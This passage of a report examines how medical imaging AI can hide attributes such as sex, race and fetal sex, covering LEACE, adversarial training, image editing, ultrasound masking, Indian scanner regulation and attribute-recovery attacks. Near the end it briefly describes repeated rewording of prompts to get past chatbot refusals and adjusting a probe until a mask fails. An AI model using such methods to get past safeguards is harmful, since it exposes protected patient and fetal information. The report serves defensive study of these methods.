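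Erasure did not reduce the risk either. The attacker's AUROC against neural network classifiers on RAD-DINO was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. Replacing those classifiers with linear ones cut the attacker's AUROC to 0.694 without making diagnosis worse. Removing sex, age and race therefore does not make a model private in general. In this study, it did narrow the gap in missed disease between age groups, and it lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

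### Attributes associated with the disease

LEACE equalises the averages of whole groups, which causes a problem when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose half the men and a tenth of the women in a dataset have a disease, and a perfect score gives 1 to sick patients and 0 to healthy ones. The men then average 0.5 and the women 0.1. To equalise these averages, an edit could lower every man's score by 0.4. A healthy woman would still score 0 but a healthy man would score −0.4, so anyone who knows that a patient is healthy could read the patient's sex from the score.

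He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear scores. If the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, any edit that hides the attribute from linear probes both in the whole population and among patients with the same diagnosis also removes the linear information about the disease. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed a related problem in text, where embeddings could hide gender across all professions and still reveal it among nurses. In some experiments, they trained each probe on people from a single profession.

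The version of LEACE that He and colleagues propose removes the embeddings' covariance with the attribute separately among patients with and without the disease. It deletes at most two directions, and the hospital can apply the same edit to every embedding without knowing the diagnosis.

They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had treatment. The two were strongly associated, with 88% of the images with a tube also showing a collapsed lung.

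| RAD-DINO embeddings | Original | LEACE | LEACE by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attack | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

The new version hid the tube about as well as ordinary LEACE and kept far more of the information about the lung. Neither version came close to stopping the best attack, which could use a neural network. An older method, which subtracts the average difference between the groups from each patient's embedding, made the tube easier for the neural network to detect. It raised the network's AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited embeddings, probably for the same reason that the healthy men stood out at −0.4.

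On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the new version helped only when the two attributes were strongly associated. A developer might therefore choose it for age, which is associated with many diseases, and find that ordinary LEACE works just as well for fetal sex. The new version also leaves in place any information about the attribute that can be inferred from the diagnosis. That is reasonable when the attribute is a chest tube, but it would be a flaw if the law forbade revealing sex and the diagnosis were a disorder that occurs almost only in boys.

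### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to keep the attribute out of the embedding from the start. The developer trains the encoder E and the disease classifier C as usual, and adds a second classifier A, the adversary, which tries to predict the attribute from the embedding. The aim is to find

min over E and C, max over A, of L_disease − λ L_attribute

L_disease is the disease classifier's error, L_attribute is the adversary's error, and λ sets the weight of L_attribute relative to L_disease. The adversary reduces L_attribute, while the encoder changes the embedding to increase it.

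Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to do both at once. They wanted features that would not reveal which collection an image came from, so that a classifier trained on one collection would work on another. They inserted a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the embedding forward unchanged, but during the backward pass, which computes how each weight affected the error, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ.

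Suppose that, for one weight in the encoder, the disease error has a gradient of 0.3, the adversary's error has a gradient of 0.5, and λ is 1. Training the encoder to help both classifiers would use 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and lower the weight. With the reversal layer, training uses 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and raises the weight a little. This makes the attribute harder to predict but also increases the disease error. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the layer with two equations that no ordinary function could satisfy together, R(x) = x and dR/dx = −I.

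*Stride-Net* (2026) applies gradient reversal to chest X-rays. Its total loss is

L = L_c + αL_GOT + βL_s − γL_conf

L_c is the diagnostic error, L_GOT aligns the embedding with the meaning of the disease labels, and L_conf is the adversary's error. L_s is the error of another classifier that predicts the attribute from the same embedding. As written, the βL_s term rewards the encoder for keeping the attribute, so the outcome depends on how the developer sets β and γ.

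Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, used an adversary on embeddings that an existing model had produced. That model turned each chest CT scan into 1,408 numbers. Their network compressed these to 500 and learned to rebuild the original 1,408 from them, while an adversary tried to predict age and sex from the 500. This approach suits hospitals that receive embeddings from a company and cannot retrain its model.

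On 2,199 test patients, the AUROC of a linear probe for sex fell from 0.999 to 0.669, and the average error for age rose from 2.7 years to 4.2. The patients were all between 55 and 74, so if their ages were evenly spread, always guessing the middle of the range would give an average error of about five years. Lung cancer prediction did not get worse. Its accuracy stayed at 98.6% for cancer within a year, which is weak evidence because few patients develop cancer that soon, but its AUROC also rose slightly.

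Zheng and colleagues conclude that their method removes age and sex effectively, but they tested for leftover information only with linear models. On RAD-DINO, a linear probe found a similar amount of sex information after LEACE (0.683), although a neural network could still recover nearly all the sex information. The CT embeddings may hide sex better than that, but a linear test cannot show whether they do.

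An encoder's success against the adversary used in training is little evidence that it would succeed against a stronger one. The encoder is trained to hide only what that adversary can detect, so it can succeed by encoding the attribute in a form the adversary misses. The adversary also has to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step, while an attacker who arrives after training faces a fixed encoder and can take as long as necessary to train a larger network. Ravfogel and colleagues cite experiments on text by Elazar and Goldberg (2018), who found that even a new classifier with the same design as the adversary could often recover an attribute that had seemed hidden.

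A high error for the adversary is the wrong target. If an adversary gets the sex of every fetus wrong, it has the highest possible error, but anyone can reverse its answers to learn the sex of every fetus.

### Editing the image

Editing the scan itself to remove the attribute should keep it out of every embedding that any model later makes from that scan. Hu and colleagues proposed such a method, the attribute-neutral framework, in 2024. Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari rebuilt it with a different kind of network in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026).

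The editor has an encoder that compresses the X-ray and a decoder that redraws it with a chosen value of the attribute. It trains against a second network, which judges whether an image looks real and which sex or age group it shows. The editor's loss is

L = 100 L_rec + 10 L_cls + L_adv

L_rec measures how much the new image differs from the original, L_cls measures whether it shows the chosen attribute, and L_adv measures whether it looks real. The large weight on L_rec is meant to preserve signs of disease. Setting α to 0 keeps the patient's sex, setting it to 1 switches it, and setting it to 0.5 is meant to produce an image halfway between male and female.

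The original encoder was convolutional, so it built up its representation of an X-ray from small neighbouring regions. Solomon and colleagues replaced it with a transformer, which divides the X-ray into 256 patches and relates every patch to every other. They trained both versions on the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, and used a separate network to predict sex and age from the edited images. On the unedited X-rays, that network reached 0.997 for sex and 0.94 for age.

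| Editor | Sex, α = 0.5 | Sex, α = 1 | Age, α = 0.5 | Age, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, as Hu and colleagues reported it | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Convolutional, retrained by Solomon and colleagues | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

At the neutral setting, the transformer hid sex better than either convolutional version, but its AUROC of 0.83 is still far from chance. The X-rays still reveal sex at stronger settings, although Solomon and colleagues describe the very low AUROCs there as near-complete suppression. An AUROC of 0.02 means that the network ranked almost every pair of patients the wrong way round, so someone who knew about the edit could reverse the answers and score 0.98.

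The neutral setting also looks fragile. The network recognised sex almost perfectly up to α = 0.4 and got it almost perfectly backwards from 0.6. The drop at 0.5 may be partly because only some images had switched by then, and a classifier trained on images edited at that setting might do better than 0.83.

A diagnostic network trained on X-rays that the transformer had edited to hide sex reached an average AUROC of 0.776 across 15 labels. The average was 0.762 when the edits hid age and 0.802 with unedited images.

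The comparison with the convolutional editor is less informative. The retrained version hardly changed the images, yet the diagnostic network trained on its output scored about 0.5, the same as guessing. Hu and colleagues got good diagnostic results from a convolutional editor, so something probably went wrong in the retraining. Solomon and colleagues also removed the connections that carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder. They suspect these connections let traces of the patient's sex back into the image. If so, removing them may explain part of the improvement.

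They suggest storing the edited X-rays beside the originals so that doctors can compare the two. That makes sense when the purpose is fairness, but if the attribute is forbidden, users must not have access to the original, because it still shows everything the editor removed.

### Unlearning and filtering the training data

Unlearning began as a way to remove particular people's records from a finished model, for example when a patient withdraws consent. *REMEDI* (2026) gives the usual definition. Call the training method A, the full training data D, the records to forget D_f and the rest D_r. An unlearning method U should produce a model that behaves like one that never saw the forgotten records:

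U(D_f, A(D)) ≈ A(D_r)

A common test checks whether an attacker can tell that the forgotten records were in the training data. If the attacker does no better than guessing, the model passes.

The most reliable method is to filter out the records and retrain from scratch. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* notes that retraining can take days or weeks on specialised hardware, and that faster methods with formal guarantees remain largely experimental for the deep networks common in imaging. Most researchers therefore use approximations.

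*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) compares several unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the records to forget, which raises the model's error on them. Another method adds small adjustable parts to the later layers and trains only those. A third, SCRUB, uses a teacher model trained only on the remaining data. It trains a student model to match the teacher's outputs on those data and to diverge from them on the forgotten records.

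Recent results on medical images are encouraging for this original purpose. Falcao and Cordeiro (2025), in *Análise de Desaprendizado de Máquina em Modelos de Classificação de Imagens Médicas*, tested the SalUn method on images of tissue, abdominal organs and blood cells, and found that it came close to full retraining. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) extends unlearning from single records to whole types of data, which could help a hospital that has retired a scanner. *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* describes a method that forgets 1% to 10% of patients and is designed to avoid making predictions less fair to the groups that remain.

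None of this removes an attribute. Every patient has a sex, so no set of records teaches the model about sex and nothing else. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* comes closest, in an experiment on a model that predicts whether a person in a photograph is smiling. The training data had about 60,000 smiling women but only 10,000 smiling men, and the researchers used unlearning to weaken the link between gender and smiling. Even if the model stopped relying on gender to detect a smile, a probe might still read gender from its embedding.

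Filtering whole groups out of the training data does not remove the attribute either. Glocker and colleagues could still read race from a model trained only on White patients, and even from a network with random weights.

A more promising option for a developer of fetal ultrasound software is to filter out training images that show the genitals. The network would then have no examples of that anatomy to learn from, and would probably represent it less well. But the remaining images would still contain other clues to the fetus's sex, such as the volume of the skull. Anyone with the weights could also retrain the network on a small set of the excluded images, much as Song and Shmatikov retrained a gender classifier to recognise faces. The developer would still have to probe the finished model, using scans of fetuses whose sex was recorded, to measure how well the filtering had worked.

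## The case for controlling outputs and access

Radiologists sometimes have to report the sex of a fetus. K Prabhakar Reddy, a past president of the Indian Radiology and Imaging Association, told South First that when a fetus has certain malformations or a disorder of sexual development, the radiologist has a legal and ethical duty to inform the gynaecologist. People who favour output filters and access control would therefore keep the model's ability to identify fetal sex for doctors who need it, hide the result from everyone else, and limit who may own or run the machine.

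Filtering an ultrasound display is also easier than concept erasure. Erasure has to prevent any probe that someone might train from recovering fetal sex, while a filter only has to hide the genitals, which people looking at the screen use to judge it. An inspector can check the filter by scanning a patient and watching the display, without examining the software. A hospital can switch the filter off for a patient whose fetus may have a sex-linked disorder, and record who did so.

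Access to scanners is easier to control than what doctors say. Each scanner has a serial number and stands in a particular room, so officials can count, inspect and seize scanners in a way they can't with remarks made to a family in private. This advantage mostly disappears for an AI model whose weights people can copy, but it remains if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Controls on outputs and access also support each other, because someone who gets around an output filter still needs access to a machine.

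### Covering the genitals on the screen

In 2019, Lakra and colleagues built an early filter that blocks whole frames showing fetal sex, which also hides everything else in those frames from the doctor. They trained its network on scans of 50 women who were 12 to 20 weeks pregnant, and it classified 83.6% of frames correctly. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged frames that reveal the sex) and recall (the share of revealing frames that the network flags), was only 70%.

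The prototype in *A Deep Learning Approach for Masking Fetal Gender in Ultrasound Images* masks only the genitals. It locates them with an object detector (a network that draws a box around whatever it has learned to find) and blanks out the box. Of the nine detectors tested, YOLOv5L performed best.

The researchers knew of no public collection of scans for this purpose, so they searched pregnancy forums and gathered 1,011 images that showed the genitals. They added 2,609 ordinary views of the head, abdomen, chest and cervix from a research collection. Of all these images, they kept 543 for the final test, including 152 that showed the genitals.

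This test was probably easier than working in a real clinic. The team discarded small and blurry forum images, but a live scan contains many poor frames. The revealing and ordinary images also came from different sources, so the detector may have told some of them apart by their general appearance. The team also left out views of the thigh bone, because some showed the genitals and would have confused the labels. According to Mohammed Zeeshan Ali, an honest scan can show the genitals in those views.

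At its best setting, the detector reached an F1 of 92%. It placed a mask wrongly about once in every 170 images, and a misplaced mask could cover a defect in the brain or abdomen.

A medical expert then tried to judge sex from 100 of the revealing images, first with the masks and then without. With the masks, the expert identified the sex in 5% of the images, all of them cases where the detector had missed the genitals and drawn no mask. This is a good result for a prototype, but it comes from a single expert, who had also advised the team on the design. The researchers warn against treating their figures as a guide to performance in practice.

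The masks were tested on a person, not a classifier, which might find clues that a person would miss. The annotators drew every box as a square so that its shape would not differ between the sexes. But in one of the two views, they placed the edge of a boy's genitals near the side of the box and the edge of a girl's in the centre, so the mask's size or position could still hint at the sex.

### From one image to a whole scan

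A live scan shows many frames, and one unmasked frame can be enough. At the standard setting, the detector's recall was 0.855, so it missed 14.5% of the revealing images. If it missed each frame independently, the chance of at least one miss in n revealing frames would be

P(at least one miss) = 1 − 0.855ⁿ

For 20 frames this is 1 − 0.044, or about 96%.

The team tried two ways of reducing the misses. The first keeps the last mask on screen for a few more frames when the detector stops finding anything, and it cut misses by 56% on four video clips. The second also compares the current frame with the last one in which the detector found the genitals, and holds the mask if they are similar. It cut misses by 85%, which would lower the miss rate from 14.5% to about 2.2%.

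| Revealing frames | Detector alone | Hold the last mask | Hold it while frames are similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 54% | 28% | 10% |
| 20 | 96% | 73% | 36% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 98% | 73% |

These percentages are rough. The team measured the reductions at a more sensitive setting than the one that gave a recall of 0.855, so the starting miss rate was probably lower. Some misses may have been harmless, since the test counted a mask as a miss if it overlapped too little with the right area, even if it hid something. If the miss rate were the expert's 5% instead, the chance of a leak in 20 frames without any holding would be 64%. To bring that chance below 1%, the filter would have to miss no more than about one revealing frame in 2,000.

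Neighbouring frames in a video are almost identical, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the next. If all 20 frames were identical, it would miss all of them or none, and the chance of a leak would be 14.5% instead of 96%. The true figure for the detector alone should lie somewhere between. But consecutive misses reveal more, since a person can make out the anatomy more easily in a half-second gap than in a single frame. The team noticed only occasional missed frames in its videos and no long gaps. Holding the previous mask works well for such brief misses, but it cannot help before the detector first finds the genitals, because there is no mask to hold.

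The person moving the scanning head decides which frames appear. A radiologist measuring the skull may produce no revealing frames, leaving the filter nothing to block. Someone who wants to know the sex can tilt the head, zoom in or change the brightness until the detector fails. The detector learned from clear images of two standard views, so it is likely to do worse at odd angles. An average miss rate is therefore fairly accurate for an honest clinic but much too low for a dishonest one, where the miss rate on the worst view matters more.

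### What Indian hospitals want from a filter

An Indian hospital association wants ultrasound software that masks the sex of the fetus, so that technicians can fill in for radiologists. The association, which claims to represent nearly 15,000 hospitals, has approached the leading ultrasound makers, according to ThePrint's *Ultrasound that doesn't reveal sex of foetus in the works*. The Delhi radiologist Harsh Mahajan called the project feasible and estimated that only about a tenth of ultrasound scans involve a pregnancy, with many of the rest in cardiology and critical care.

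The request would change the filter's purpose. Today a radiologist sees the sex and does not disclose it, so a mask on the patient's screen or prints would only be an added safeguard. If technicians are to replace radiologists, the mask has to hide the sex from the person holding the probe, who has the most control over the view. A filter good enough for the patient's screen or prints might be far too weak for that.

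India has already accepted a simpler output control. Some clinics use AI to turn 3D scans into lifelike portraits of the fetus, which vendors advertise as "8K". South First reports that developers let the software enhance only the face, hands and upper body, and that the central authorities approved it because of these safeguards. The same software could in theory sharpen the genitals, so the approval depends on limiting what the product shows.

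### Models that decline to answer

Developers of general-purpose AI models also control outputs by training the models to refuse certain requests. When OpenAI added image input to GPT-4 in 2023, it trained the model to refuse most requests to state the race or other sensitive traits of a person in a picture. The company's 2025 usage policies forbid customers from using biometric data to infer sensitive attributes.

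OpenAI trained GPT-4o, released in 2024, to refuse to infer traits that the input gives no basis for judging, such as intelligence from a voice, and to answer cautiously about traits that the input plausibly reveals, such as an accent. On voice recordings, the share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one.

These tests are weak evidence about medical images, where the distinction itself also works badly. Most radiologists would have said that nobody can judge race from a chest X-ray, until Gichoya and colleagues showed that a network can. A developer who relied on human opinion about what an image reveals would have made the same mistake. Fetal sex raises a different problem. A doctor may legitimately ask whether a fetus has ambiguous genitals, but a general-purpose model usually cannot check who is asking, so it must either refuse some doctors or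 answer some parents.

Refusals also don't stop a user who has the embeddings or weights, since that user can try to extract the forbidden attribute without asking the model. But a reliable refusal would be a real obstacle for a patient or parent who has only a chat window.

### Licences for scanners and operators

India has controlled access to ultrasound since long before AI could read the scans. *Process of Renewal of PC&PNDT License*, by Deshikulu, Sodhi and colleagues, describes how the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi renewed its five-year licence in 2022. For every machine, the hospital had to supply the make, serial number, installation date, floor and room, and state whether it was fixed or mobile. Each doctor who used a machine had to sign an affidavit promising never to test for fetal sex.

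Officials then inspected the departments and checked the records. For every scan of a pregnant woman, a clinic fills in Form F and must keep it for two years with a copy of her identity card, the referral slip and the report. The clinic must also report to the authorities each month. The list of machines is thorough, but the law treats a licence renewal as granted if the authority does not respond within 90 days.

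The rules on operators took longer to settle. Phansalkar Joshi's *Compilation and Analysis of Case Law on Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostics Techniques* (2013) describes a case from Uttar Pradesh in which practitioners with degrees in homeopathy had registered their ultrasound clinics. Officials later told them they were not qualified, and the Allahabad High Court agreed in 2011. Even a registered doctor needed a postgraduate qualification, six months of training or a year's experience in imaging. Officials had therefore registered people whom the law excluded, and the practitioners said this happened after officials had checked their qualifications.

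In 2008 the Gujarat High Court held that an incomplete Form F is itself an offence, equivalent to breaking the ban on sex determination unless the doctor proves otherwise. Prosecutors therefore do not have to show what a doctor told a family. But a clinic that is only careless with the form can face the same charge as one that breaks the ban, and a doctor who breaks the ban can avoid this charge by completing the form. Phansalkar Joshi found that most cases under the Act concerned unregistered centres and that very few dealt with sex selection itself.

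Portable scanners are harder to restrict to one room. According to a government answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, officials could confiscate unregistered machines from May 2011, and the government banned mobile use of portable scanners in February 2012. A clinic could still own a portable scanner but had to use it where it was registered.

Restrictions on sales apply earlier, before anyone uses a machine. Khatun (2018), in *Ultrasound, CT scanners, MRI, X-Ray to fall under Drugs Act*, reported a plan to bring the import, manufacture and sale of ultrasound machines under India's drug law, mainly because of the skewed sex ratio. NATHEALTH's *Digital Governance System for Ultrasound Devices* (2024), a draft from a healthcare industry body, proposed a central registry that would give each scanner a permanent unique number. The proposal suggests that officials still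 could not easily track a machine from one owner to the next.

It is hard to tell how well these controls work. A health minister told parliament that authorities had sealed and seized 3,521 ultrasound machines for offences under the Act, according to Medical Dialogues. The seizures show that officials use their powers, but the total covers many years, and some of the offences may have been faulty paperwork. In December 2025, almost 14 years after the ban on mobile use, Karnataka's health minister was still calling for regulation of portable scanners (Deccan Herald, *Minister Dinesh Gundu Rao calls for regulation of portable ultrasound scanning machines*). Mishra and Jain describe unregulated online sales of such devices in *Online tech sales fuel sex-selective abortions in India*.

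Registration also covers equipment that could not reveal the sex of a fetus. An article in *The Hindu*, summarised by the exam-coaching site SuperKalam (2026), makes this complaint about the high-frequency probes doctors use to detect cancer. If the article is right, regulators could exempt those probes at little risk. A hardware limit would protect the attribute better than a mask because nobody can switch the limit off.

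### The silent observer in Kolhapur

Form F is useful only if centres file it and fill it in truthfully. Kolhapur, a district of Maharashtra with one of the worst sex ratios in the state, had about 250 centres, which carried out more than 12,000 scans of pregnant women a month. Officials found that some centres filed no form for an illegal scan and others filed false ones. They cited a study in which 56% of doctors said the information on the forms was false.

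In March 2010 the district's chief administrator, the Collector, introduced a recorder called the silent observer. As Bombay High Court's *Imaging Association vs Union Of India* (2011) explains, the device sat on the scanner and stored the video of every scan. Officials could find scans that a centre had not reported by comparing the number of recordings with the number of forms. They could also check the images against the details on a form. For example, a doctor might record a fetus as younger than 12 weeks so that an abortion after a sex test would look like an ordinary early one, but the video would show the fetus's true age.

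Radiologists challenged the scheme because patients had not agreed to let officials see their scans, but the court rejected this argument. The recordings stayed on the machine, and officials opened them only if they suspected an offence, and only with the centre's doctor present. The court also approved a rule that centres must submit Form F online within 24 hours, since nobody could check 150,000 paper forms a year.

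Centres filed 9,902 forms in October 2009, 11,908 in June 2010 and 15,597 in May 2011, an increase of 58% overall. Pressure on doctors to report probably explains much of the rise. It is uncertain how much the recorder itself contributed, because the Collector ordered online filing in January 2011, between the last two counts, and the counts come from different months of the year.

The Collector's lawyer also said that the sex ratio had improved from 839 girls per 1,000 boys in May 2010 to 876 in January 2011. An effect by then is possible, since a scan at 12 to 20 weeks affects births about five or six months later. But if each ratio covers only one month of births, the figures are too noisy to prove much. With two or three scans per pregnancy, 12,000 scans a month implies roughly 5,000 births. With that many births, the ratio would differ by 37 or more between two months over a quarter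 of the time by chance alone.

A government committee led by the doctor P.P. Doke, however, found no significant effect on the sex ratio and called the device "useless" because doctors could easily detach it, Srivastava reported in *Maharashtra government's Silent Observer can do little to save girl child*. Jignesh Thakker, who had argued the radiologists' case in court, said a doctor only had to remove a thin tape seal to detach it. His side asked the court to make the committee's report public, but the court refused. As one of the device's main opponents, Thakker had reason to stress its flaws, but a member of the committee also said detachment had happened in Kolhapur.

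The committee began its work within six months of the installation, too early to measure an effect on births. The timing does not weaken its finding about detachment or its complaint that officials did not regularly check the images. DNA, a Mumbai newspaper, reported that officials downloaded data from 10 to 15 devices a month. At that rate, they would reach each device about once every 16 to 25 months.

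Better seals would not fix a more basic limit, which is that a recorder stores only what was on the screen, while the offence may be telling the family the sex afterwards. The video can show that a doctor lingered over the genitals, but if a doctor glimpses them during a normal scan and later tells the parents, the recording looks just like a lawful one. An activist quoted in DNA's *Silent observers fails to curb the underreporting of sonography* said her organisation had found two doctors doing sex tests on machines fitted with the device.

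In response to the complaints about tampering, the manufacturer, Magnum Opus, produced a new version, the Active Tracker, which starts automatically and sends a text message if someone detaches it. The committee's report on this version was inconclusive, according to DNA's *Pan-Maha Silent Observer plan put in cold storage*. Maharashtra then shelved its plan to use the devices across the state. Each one cost about 30,000 rupees, nobody had agreed who should pay, and only one company made them.

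In Lok Sabha's *Decline in Sex Ratio* (2012), the national health ministry told parliament that districts could use the silent observer but that it did not endorse any particular technology. Magnum Opus has since claimed that its system is in use in more than 60 districts, with 2,000 Active Trackers installed, and that it has had "tremendous results". A fair test would be to fit trackers in some districts before others and compare births, much as Nandi and Deolalikar compared states with and without a ban.

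### Blocking advertisements in search engines

India has also tried to keep families from finding a clinic. The Act bans advertisements for sex determination, and in 2008 the activist Sabu Mathew George asked the Supreme Court to apply the ban to search engines. In September 2016 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo agreed to block advertisements automatically when people searched for any of about 40 listed terms. That November the court told the government to set up an agency to receive complaints, and gave the companies 36 hours to remove material the agency reported. The court closed the case in December 2017 and left the remaining technical questions to an expert committee.

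The court also said that people could still search for information that was not advertising. Without that limit, the block could have hidden medical advice, news reports and research on sex selection. But people can easily avoid a list of terms by using a different word or another language, and many families probably hear about clinics from relatives or local agents. It is unclear whether the orders prevented any sex tests.

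Social media have since created a similar problem. In Lok Sabha's *Gender Prediction on Social Media Platform* (2024), a member of parliament asked what the government was doing about videos that promote predicting the sex of a fetus, and the health ministry replied that it was taking steps to regulate them. Such videos may be less dangerous than a clinic's advertisement, since folk methods of prediction are no better than guessing, but a family that believes a prediction may still act on it.

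### India's position on AI for ultrasound

The strictest access control is to keep a product off the market. Bharadwaj KSS's company, Endimension Technology, makes AI for X-rays, CT scans and MRI. He told South First that the company had considered ultrasound, but the regulators' answer was very clear: "It is not allowed at all right now." He thinks the law should treat a model like a radiologist, who may know the fetus's sex but may not reveal it. He therefore claims that nobody can extract what a model was not designed to output.

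South First gives two reasons for treating models differently from radiologists. Developers may not be able to control everything that users infer from a model's outputs. And while a radiologist decides scan by scan, a model applies the same learned patterns to thousands of scans, so any flaw would affect every clinic that used it.

A regulator could partly test whether the outputs reveal fetal sex by running the product on scans of fetuses whose sex is known and checking whether its measurements or confidence scores differ between boys and girls. Some differences would not indicate a problem, since boys' heads are slightly larger on average and a radiologist's measurements show that too. This test would cover a product that runs on the developer's servers and returns only its answers. For software installed in the clinic, the regulator would also have to consider whether users could access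 the embeddings or weights.

The legal basis for the refusal is harder to establish. South First cites no order or regulation, and no published rule appears to set out a general ban, so its report depends mainly on Bharadwaj's account of what officials told his company. The Act does not mention AI. Section 6 forbids using a technique for the purpose of determining sex, and a program that measures the thigh bone does not do that. But the rules that the Bombay High Court quoted allow inspection of any place with equipment "capable" of determining sex before birth. If officials applied that wording to software, it might cover a model that encodes sex, whatever the model's purpose. Even then, capable equipment usually only has to be registered, since every ordinary ultrasound machine can show the sex.

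The political climate favours caution. When the board that oversees the Act met in October 2025, the health minister called for strict implementation, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Union Health Minister Shri J P Nadda convenes 31st Meeting* (2025). There has been more progress on speeding up paperwork. Reddy says scanner registrations sometimes take three to four months to approve, and Legality Simplified describes a proposal to make officials decide on them within 70 days.

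American regulators view such software differently. Digital Watch's *FDA clears AI software for fetal ultrasound* reports that they cleared a BioticsAI product that looks for fetal abnormalities and checks whether a scan covers all the necessary anatomy. The United States has no equivalent of India's ban on telling parents the fetus's sex, so its regulators had little reason to ask whether the model encoded it.

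The refusal in India does not seem to extend to research. India Med Today's *Aarthi Scans & Labs and Origin Medical Advance AI-Enabled Prenatal Ultrasound* reports that an Indian chain of clinics and a company that develops AI for fetal scans have worked together for five years. They have built and validated tools that capture images automatically, find anatomical landmarks and measure the fetus. The announcement does not mention approval for sale in India. The work is consistent with Bharadwaj's account if regulators let companies develop and test such tools but not sell them to clinics. In that case, clinics abroad could be using software tested on Indian patients before Indian clinics can buy it.

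## Can a determined user recover the attribute?

Developers usually check a safeguard with one method, such as a linear probe or an expert's review of masked images. An adversarial user can choose a different method and keep trying. Their chance of success depends mostly on whether they have only the model's answers, or also its embeddings, its weights or the scan.

### Users who see only the answers

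Take a product that reports only whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Suppose it says yes for a share p₁ of one group of patients and a smaller share p₂ of another. An attacker who sees nothing else can do no better than guess the first group after a yes and the second after a no. That is right for p₁ of the first group and 1 − p₂ of the second, so the balanced accuracy is

½ (1 + p₁ − p₂)

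Glocker and colleagues report that 27% of White patients and 16% of Black patients in MIMIC-CXR have this fluid. Even a product that never made a mistake would therefore let an attacker tell these two groups apart with a balanced accuracy of 0.555, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

If p₁ equals p₂, the answer reveals nothing about the attribute. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, used this as a defence. They tested two existing methods that train a model to treat groups alike, using criminal records, census data, photographs of faces and 15,830 records of how patients used medical services. Their attacker saw only the model's predictions but had plenty of examples of people whose race and sex were known. In the census records 90% of people were White, so an attack could look accurate by always answering "White", and their attack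 corrected for such imbalances. Both methods brought the corrected attack close to guessing.

The defence suits some medical products better than others. To equalise its answers in MIMIC-CXR, a product would have to miss fluid in some White patients or report it in Black patients who don't have it, and few hospitals would accept those errors to remove an advantage of 0.055. There is no medical reason for a tool that judges whether a fetal scan is sharp enough to measure to answer differently for boys and girls, so equalising its answers should barely reduce its accuracy.

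Products that report many findings reveal more. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, the disease labels in hospital records identified Black patients with an AUROC of at most 0.61. A model's scores could reveal more than these labels, because scores of 0.95 and 0.62 both count as a yes, but how common each is may differ between groups. When Glocker and colleagues plotted their disease model's scores for fluid and for "no finding", they saw no obvious pattern by sex or race. Statistical tests found small differences for Black patients in the fluid scores and for Asian patients in the "no finding" scores. The leak is probably small, but its size is unknown because Glocker and colleagues did not train a classifier to exploit these differences.

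The closest direct test used photographs rather than medical images. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) describes a model trained to detect smiles and an attacker who tried to infer gender from its scores. The attacker was right 56.5% of the time before the researchers adjusted the model to treat men and women more alike, and 47.5% afterward, about the same as guessing. The adjustment made little difference to an attacker with the model's embeddings, who was right 83.4% of the time before it and 82.9% after.

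Comparing a classifier's scores before and after an update is a more promising way to recover the attribute than submitting the same scan twice to one version, which normally returns the same scores. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* argues that fairness adjustments tend to lower the scores of the larger group and raise those of the smaller one, so the change in a person's score is a clue to their group. An attacker could collect scores before and after a company updates its product, so a developer who removes an attribute after release can't assume that the old scores are harmless.

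A chatbot's restrictions are easier to get around, since a user can reword the same request many times. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review earlier attacks on language models in *Deep Ignorance* and conclude that prompts can reliably get harmful answers out of models trained to refuse. They expect question filters to stop many attacks but not all. If each rewording independently had a 1% chance of working, a user who tried 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

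Even if an attack gets a chatbot to name a patient's race from an X-ray, the answer may be a guess, and the user has no easy way to check it. None of these attacks involved medical scans, so it is unclear how much they would reveal about a patient.

A user of a masked ultrasound display can move the scanning head and, in effect, try again every second to see the forbidden attribute. A detector that misses one revealing image in seven is therefore unlikely to keep the attribute hidden for long.

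### Embeddings after adversarial training

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that developers can easily misjudge adversarial training. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets.

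| Task and attribute | Without adversarial training | Adversary during training | New classifier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

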